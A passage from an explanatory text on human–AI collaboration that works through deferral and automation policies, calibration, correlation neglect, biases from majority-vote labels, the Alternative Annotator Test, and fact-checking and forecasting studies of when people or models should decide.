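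Learning a policy requires data on how the model and the experts perform on the same cases. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) studies what is possible without such data. Each participant, whether a person or a model, gives a probability that the answer is yes. These probabilities are calibrated. For example, of the cases to which a participant gives a probability of 0.6, 60% turn out to be yes. A collaboration strategy is any fixed rule that turns the participants' probabilities into a single yes-or-no answer. The paper calls a strategy reliable if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate participant.

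They prove that a reliable strategy must essentially always follow the same participant, even though reliability seems a very low bar. The following example shows why. Two clinics each have 100 patients, a model and a doctor.

| Patients | Model's probability of illness | Doctor's probability | Ill in clinic A | Ill in clinic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 12 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 12 | 0 |
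| 48 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 24 | 36 |
| 28 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 12 |

In both clinics, the model and the doctor are calibrated, and each diagnoses 64 patients correctly when calling everyone with a probability above 0.5 ill. Suppose both clinics defer to the doctor on the patients for whom the model is less confident, those it gives a probability of 0.6. The hybrid diagnoses 76 patients correctly in clinic B but only 52 in clinic A, fewer than the model or the doctor alone. Following whichever is more confident gives the same results, as does averaging the two probabilities.

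The model performs the same in each clinic, and so does the doctor. The clinics differ in the 24 patients on whom the model and the doctor disagree. The doctor's probabilities can be calibrated across all the patients who receive a given probability and still be badly miscalibrated among those for whom the model gives a different one.

The theorem allows an exception for certainty. If a calibrated participant gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, that answer is certain to be right, so a strategy can safely follow it whatever the others say. A probability of 0.95 doesn't provide the same guarantee. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one side the main responsibility and letting the other correct only obvious errors, as automated line calls do in tennis.

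This is a limited argument for full automation, because the theorem concerns the worst possible setting, and a strategy that fails there may do well in most real ones. The theorem also doesn't favour the model over the doctor, since leaving every case to the doctor is just as reliable. It no longer applies once the organisation has outcomes for cases that both the model and the doctor have judged. In the example of the two clinics, one case where the model and the doctor disagreed and the outcome is known would be enough to tell the clinics apart. Real clinics would need many more such cases, but a small trial could still be worth its cost.

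### People who count the same evidence twice

A person who combines the model's prediction with their own knowledge in the ideal way can never do worse than the model, because they could always ignore their own knowledge. Real people can do worse, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calculates when a common mistake called correlation neglect makes them do so. People who make this mistake treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence, even when it rests partly on facts they have already taken into account.

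In their model, the outcome is a number and the loss is squared error. The person and the AI each observe a noisy signal of the outcome. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its noise, and the precisions are τ_H for the person and τ_A for the AI. Before seeing any signal, everyone knows the outcome with precision τ₀. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The expected losses are

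AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)

Person who neglects the overlap: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The second term is the penalty for the overlap. The table gives the losses when τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and the person already has half of the AI's evidence.

| AI precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person who neglects overlap | Ideal combiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.480 | 0.467 |
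| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.429 |
| 1.8 | 0.500 | 0.357 | 0.388 | 0.355 |

With a weak AI, even the person who neglects the overlap does better than the person or the AI alone. Once the AI's precision passes about 1.41, full automation beats the person who neglects the overlap, though not the ideal combiner. In general, the AI alone beats that person when τ_A exceeds

[τ_H − 2λτ₀ + √((τ_H − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτ_H(τ₀ + τ_H))] / (4λ)

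More overlap lowers this threshold. In the example, when overlap is between 50% and 75%, a weak AI also makes the person perform worse than they would alone. Above 75%, the assisted person is never the best choice, and the organisation should switch straight from the person to the AI once the AI's precision exceeds the person's.

Amin and colleagues say that automation is never optimal for an ideal combiner, but it can do equally well. If the AI already has all of the person's evidence, the ideal combiner gains nothing from adding it again, and any fee for the person's time makes full automation better. Both results concern consultation. Under deferral, the person never sees the AI's prediction and so can't double-count it. All cases in this model are alike, so if human time is free, a triage policy would give them all to the person or the AI, whichever has the more precise signal.

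The precision at which full automation becomes optimal depends on how people use the AI and on what the AI learns. Amin and colleagues suggest training people to recognise shared evidence, or training the AI to predict what people tend to miss. In the example, reducing the overlap from 50% to 25% would raise this threshold from 1.41 to 2.56.

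## What studies of human and model judges have found

To compare people with a model, researchers need a correct answer to score both against. Many tasks, such as judging whether a chatbot's reply is helpful or a message is offensive, have no correct answer apart from people's own judgment. For these tasks, researchers usually ask several people and treat the majority's answer as correct. This can make people look worse or better than they are.

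### Majority labels as truth

When data are labelled by majority vote, the majority is right by definition. If two of three doctors miss a tumour, the doctor who finds it is counted as wrong, and so is a model that finds it. The earlier formula for a random expert's error rate was e + v · (1 − 2e), where e is the probability that the majority is wrong and v is the share of experts who dissent. Majority labels set e to zero, so the measured error rate is v. All dissent then counts as human error, and the data can't show the cases where dissent from a wrong majority helps. The tweet and galaxy data described earlier are labelled this way.

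Human raters gain an unfair advantage over a model when both are scored against a majority that includes the raters' own votes. Suppose three raters answer yes-or-no questions by flipping coins. A rater disagrees with the majority only when the other two both give the opposite answer, which happens 25% of the time. Each rater therefore agrees with the majority 75% of the time, while a model that also flips a coin agrees 50% of the time. The raters' agreement rate falls to 69% with five raters and 66% with seven. With a single rater it is 100%, because the label is that rater's own answer.

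Majority voting also helps when the raters are competent. If three raters and a model are each right on 80% of questions, with independent errors, the raters' majority vote is right on 89.6%.

| Who is scored | True accuracy | Agreement with the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| A member of the panel | 80% | 84.0% |
| The model, or a rater outside the panel | 80% | 73.8% |
| A perfect model | 100% | 89.6% |

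The model appears ten percentage points less accurate than a panel member who is really no more accurate. Even a perfect model would appear to get a tenth of the questions wrong.

Researchers can avoid counting a rater's own vote in the reference answer by taking that answer from other people, as in the radiologist experiment, where the other four readers supplied it. The 2019 retinopathy study used grades that doctors agreed on through discussion, which should also correct some careless mistakes. Neither method corrects a mistake that all the experts share.

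### Leaving one rater out

In leave-one-out scoring, a researcher sets one rater aside and scores both that rater and the model against the remaining raters. The researcher repeats this for every rater and averages the results. In the coin-flip example, the raters and the model both score 50%.

For numerical answers, the method has a close connection to the variance penalty. Suppose k raters answer independently, with mean μ_h and variance V, and the model answers m. The expected squared distances from the average of the remaining raters are

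Rater: V + V/(k − 1)

Model: (m − μ_h)² + V/(k − 1)

The term V/(k − 1) comes from noise in the remaining raters' average. It is the same for the model and the human rater, so it cancels, and the model does better when (m − μ_h)² is less than V. If each rater's own answer counted towards the average, the threshold would be V · (1 − 2/k) instead of V. With three raters, that is only a third of V.

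Leave-one-out scoring still misses any bias the raters share, because it uses their mean as the truth. Suppose the raters' variance is 4 and their mean is 3 too high, while the model is exactly right. The model's squared distance from the raters' mean is 9, which is more than 4, so the raters score better. Relative to the truth, however, a randomly chosen rater has an expected squared error of 13 and the model has an error of 0.

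The method needs several labels per case, because a single label gives no information about how much raters disagree. Two labels are enough to estimate the variance, since half their squared difference equals V on average, but each rater's score then depends entirely on one other person. A third rater provides at least some consensus to compare with.

### A test for replacing annotators

Leave-one-out scoring is the basis of a statistical test that Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators, the people who label data for research. It works as follows:

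1. Set one annotator aside. On each item, compare how closely the model and that annotator match the remaining annotators.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model matches them at least as well as the annotator does, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Subtract an allowance ε from the annotator's share, because people cost more than models. The model beats the annotator if its own share is significantly higher than the result.
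4. Repeat this for every annotator. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues recommend setting ε, the margin by which a model may trail a person and still pass their test, at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. With ε at 0.2, a model can pass while being worse than the people it replaces. For example, if the model does at least as well as an expert on 75% of items and the expert does at least as well as the model on 90%, the test counts the model as beating that expert, given enough items, because the gap of 0.15 is smaller than ε.

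The researchers tested six language models from 2024 on ten datasets, though two of the models couldn't process the images in two of the datasets. Without examples in the prompt, the models passed in 25 of 56 combinations of model and dataset. The results depend heavily on the allowance, ε, which the researchers varied for four of the models. When ε was below 0.05, all four failed on every dataset but one, and when it was above 0.3, nearly all passed. The results are therefore much better evidence that the models were good value than that they were as good as people.

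Human disagreement also affects whether a model passes. In one task, annotators chose among 16 possible relationships between two words, and two annotators agreed only 33% of the time. GPT-4o passed although it matched the majority on just 38% of items. In another task, experts compared pairs of chatbot conversations, and two experts agreed 66% of the time. GPT-4o failed although it matched the majority on 68% of items. The second dataset's small size made passing harder. Still, the contrast is what the variance calculation predicts, because a model can be far from the consensus and still be closer to it than a typical annotator.

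Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal model under their test gives the majority's label, or the mean rating for numerical scores, so a model that corrects a mistake most annotators make will lose points. They also report a case in which a model did well by favoring the same score as the annotators. Experts rating the factual consistency of summaries gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral-v3, one of the weakest models in the study, also gave it very often and did at least as well as the annotators on 87% of items, compared with about 45% for the other models. Yet across all aspects of the summaries, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' scores.

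The test also can't detect incompetent annotators. If the annotators flipped coins, a model that flipped coins would pass with any positive ε, given enough items. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse the test by choosing weak annotators, and they recommend always reporting how well the annotators agree.

A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (2026), does not require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement among the labels falls. About 100 items are often enough. Models passed about half of the tests on real data, and the result depended mainly on the task. This test also measures consensus, so a model can pass by making the same mistakes as people.

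### Sending uncertain cases to people

Neither test involves a division of labour, because the model either replaces an annotator or doesn't. Google DeepMind researchers did divide cases between people and a model in a study of fact-checking, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). Raters judged whether each of 1,918 sentences, written by Google's Gemini chatbot in reply to real users, was accurate. The researchers treated the majority answer of three other people, who had special training in fact-checking, as the truth.

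The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with access to a search engine. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted answers, and took a majority vote of the rest, which averaged about 33 per sentence. They used the share of answers that agreed with this majority as the AI's confidence. The human raters were 475 online workers, who gave an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence.

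| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One human rater | 75.1% |
| Majority of human raters | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with a human majority deciding if confidence was 62% or lower | 89.3% |

The hybrid sent 280 sentences, about 15%, to people. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and the human majority on 71.3%, a difference of about 30 sentences. As in the 90/10 example, the AI was better on average but worse on a group of hard cases.

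Part of the improvement came from asking several people. In a later round, single raters were right on about 67% to 69% of the 280 sentences. Sending each sentence to one of them would have given a total accuracy of 88.7% to 89.0%. That would still have beaten full automation, but with roughly 60% to 80% of the gain from asking several people.

The figures also roughly show how much disagreement contributed to each side's errors. Single raters erred on 24.9% of all sentences and the majority on 19.4%, so voting removed less than a quarter of the human error. On the rest, most raters gave the same wrong answer. The AI's answer already came from a vote, so more samples from the same model would probably have changed little, and its remaining errors were mostly systematic. But the spread of its samples still identified the sentences the AI was likely to get wrong.

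Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which makes the hybrid look slightly better than it would on new ones. However, the hybrid beat the AI at a range of thresholds, so its advantage doesn't depend on that exact number. The trained raters may also share some mistakes with the online workers, in which case the labels would overstate the workers' accuracy relative to the AI's.

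The researchers then gave people information from the AI on the sentences where it was unsure. Showing only its search results and selected quotations raised single raters' accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict gave no significant improvement, because raters too often followed the AI when it was wrong. In a further round, the majority verdict of raters who saw the quotations was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and the hybrid reached 91.3%. Some of these raters had taken part before, so practice may explain part of the increase.

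By the last round, practice had raised the accuracy of single raters working without help on all sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters significantly less accurate. An organisation that had measured its raters once and kept the same arrangement would have ended up giving them useless or harmful information.

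### What deferral was worth in a fact-checking experiment

In a larger experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky directly measured deferral to a single person (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025, revised August 2026). Paid online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The statements came from a database of 41,969 that were already labeled, about 65% of them true. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers calibrated its probabilities to match how often the statements were true.

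In the first stage, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements after seeing the AI's probability x that the statement was true. Their answers gave an estimate of V(x), the chance that a person who sees x answers correctly. Automation picks the more likely answer, so its accuracy is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. A person should judge the statement when V(x) is higher than that accuracy, which is the earlier rule of deferring when the human advantage is positive.

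People were more accurate than the AI when the AI's probability was between about 0.33 and 0.69. At 0.5, where automation is no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. Outside that range, they would have done better by following the AI. The best policy was therefore to automate the statements on which the AI was confident and send the rest to people, along with the AI's probability.

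In the second stage, new participants tried this policy and four others. The table leaves out one policy, in which people made every decision but saw only a rough version of the AI's probability. Their accuracy was 72.5%.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
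| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

The best policy outperformed people deciding every case with the AI's help by 2.6 percentage points, which is the value of automation. It outperformed full automation by 1.6 points, which is the value of human judgment. Leaving some cases to people without showing them the AI's probability gained 1.4 of those 1.6 points. Showing them the probability added 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

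Each answer came from one participant, so these figures already include the loss from disagreement. The correct answers also didn't depend on the participants' votes. Both features make the experiment better evidence for deferral than studies that pool several answers or treat the majority answer as the truth. However, the participants were members of the public, and the gain could be larger or smaller with professional fact-checkers.

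The gain of 1.4 percentage points took about 19 minutes of human time per additional correct answer. In the policy where people didn't see the AI's probability, they spent an average of 16 seconds per statement, counting automated statements as zero. The gain amounts to one more correct answer for about every 71 statements. Whether it justifies the time depends on how serious a wrong answer is.

Showing people the AI's probability added so little because the AI was unsure about the statements left to them, so its probability gave them little new information. When people decided everything with the AI's help, they did worse than the AI where it was confident, mainly because they trusted their own judgment too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised people's accuracy in that arrangement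 by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. They also estimate that a program combining the AI's probability with people's answers in the best way would have reached 75.3% accuracy in this task, barely more than the 74.9% of the best deferral policy.

In this study, deferring to people helps much less when the AI is better. The researchers repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with internet access. It was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. Under the best policy, people would still decide 13.9% of them, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but accuracy would rise only to 86.7%. On most of the statements still left to people, a person would be only slightly better than the model. The gain is predicted from how people responded to GPT-4o's probabilities and was not tested with new participants.

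Errors in the database make that prediction less certain. The researchers checked 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the label and found that the label was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that proportion held for all its apparent errors, its real error rate would be about 5% rather than 13.6%. As models improve, label mistakes make up a growing share of their measured errors, and it becomes harder to tell whether a person would have done better.

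### Why most studies of human–AI teams test something else

The fact-checking results may seem to conflict with a well-known finding that adding people to an AI system usually makes it worse. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, corrected for small samples.

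Human–AI combinations did better than people alone (average effect 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or the AI (average effect −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (effect 0.46), but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

In over 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Those experiments tested consultation rather than deferral, because people could overrule the AI on any case, even where it was almost certainly right. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so they provide little evidence either way. They also divided tasks into parts, which isn't quite the same as dividing whole cases.

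The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues shows both patterns with the same task and AI. When people decided every statement with the AI's advice, accuracy was 72.3%, lower than the AI's 73.3% on its own. This matches the average result in the meta-analysis. Accuracy rose to 74.7% when people decided only the uncertain statements, without advice.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that suggests why the starting point matters. In two tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds, participants saw an AI's prediction and decided whether to follow it.

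| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. With deferral, the triage policy determines when to rely on the AI, so people don't have to make that judgment. People who are worse than the AI overall can therefore still help on the cases where they are better, as the online fact-checkers did.

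*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updated this evidence for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature and extract 1,955 effects from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone (−0.35). Only 171 of the effects came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so most of this literature can't show whether involving a person is better than full automation.

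Combinations did somewhat better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. That is consistent with the case for deferral, but the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. The researchers themselves checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

### When people and models make the same mistakes

A hybrid can reduce the loss only if people and models make different mistakes. In the fact-checking experiment, human and model judgments had a correlation of only 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. The overlap can be much larger in forecasting. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared people's forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.963 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future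 events, but only 0.216 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments.

Correlation affects averaging and deferral differently. Suppose a person and a model are equally accurate, with normally distributed errors that average zero. If their errors have correlation ρ, the squared loss of their average prediction, as a share of the loss of either one alone, is

(1 + ρ)/2

Deferral can do no better than always using whichever prediction is closer to the truth. This would require advance knowledge of who is closer, so it is an upper limit on what deferral could achieve. Its share of the loss is

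1 − (2/π) · √(1 − ρ²)

| Correlation of errors | Average of the two | Always the closer one |
|---|---|---|
| −0.963 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.216 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 0.963 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

When the correlation between human and model errors is 0.963, averaging their predictions removes about 2% of the loss, and perfect deferral removes only 17%. At 0.216, both could help a great deal. A strong negative correlation is best for averaging, because an overestimate by one cancels an underestimate by the other, but it doesn't help deferral, which has to use one of two predictions that are about equally wrong.

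Byun and Wilder study a person who wants to combine the two forecasts but doesn't know how good the model is. This person knows how the model's forecasts relate to their own, but not exactly how closely the model follows the truth. If the errors have zero or negative correlation and the model is at least somewhat informative, some way of using its forecasts is certain to reduce the squared loss. With positively correlated errors, such a guarantee exists only if

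γ < δ · (variance of the person's errors)/(variance of the person's forecasts)

Here γ is the largest covariance the errors might have, and δ is the smallest covariance the model's forecasts might have with the truth. If errors make up a quarter of the variance in the person's forecasts and δ is 0.4, then γ must be below 0.1. More accurate people have less error variance, so for the same δ, γ must be lower. Someone who knew exactly how the two forecasts relate to the truth could benefit from any new information in the model's forecast, even if the errors were positively correlated.

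The researchers tried to make the models' errors less like people's by changing the prompt, for example by asking for a contrarian view or for factors others might have missed. The correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task, falling to −0.338 with contrarian prompts for the social science predictions. In that case, combining the forecasts reduced the squared loss from 0.00524 for recalibrated human forecasts to 0.00490. On ForecastBench, the loss barely changed under any prompt.

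The correlation of 0.963 probably exaggerates how similar the avoidable errors are. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, a person forecasts 60% and a model forecasts 40%. Both forecasts are too low if the event happens and too high if it doesn't, so their errors are perfectly correlated, even though one forecast is above the true probability and the other is below it. This shared error comes from the unpredictability of the outcome, which doesn't affect whether the person or the model should decide.

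Correlated errors can also mislead researchers who use majority labels. In the earlier example, a model with 80% accuracy and independent errors agreed with a panel's majority on 73.8% of questions. Suppose an equally accurate model is wrong on every question that the majority gets wrong, which is 10.4% of them. It disagrees with the majority only on its remaining errors, which are 9.6% of questions, so it agrees 90.4% of the time, compared with 89.6% for a perfect model.
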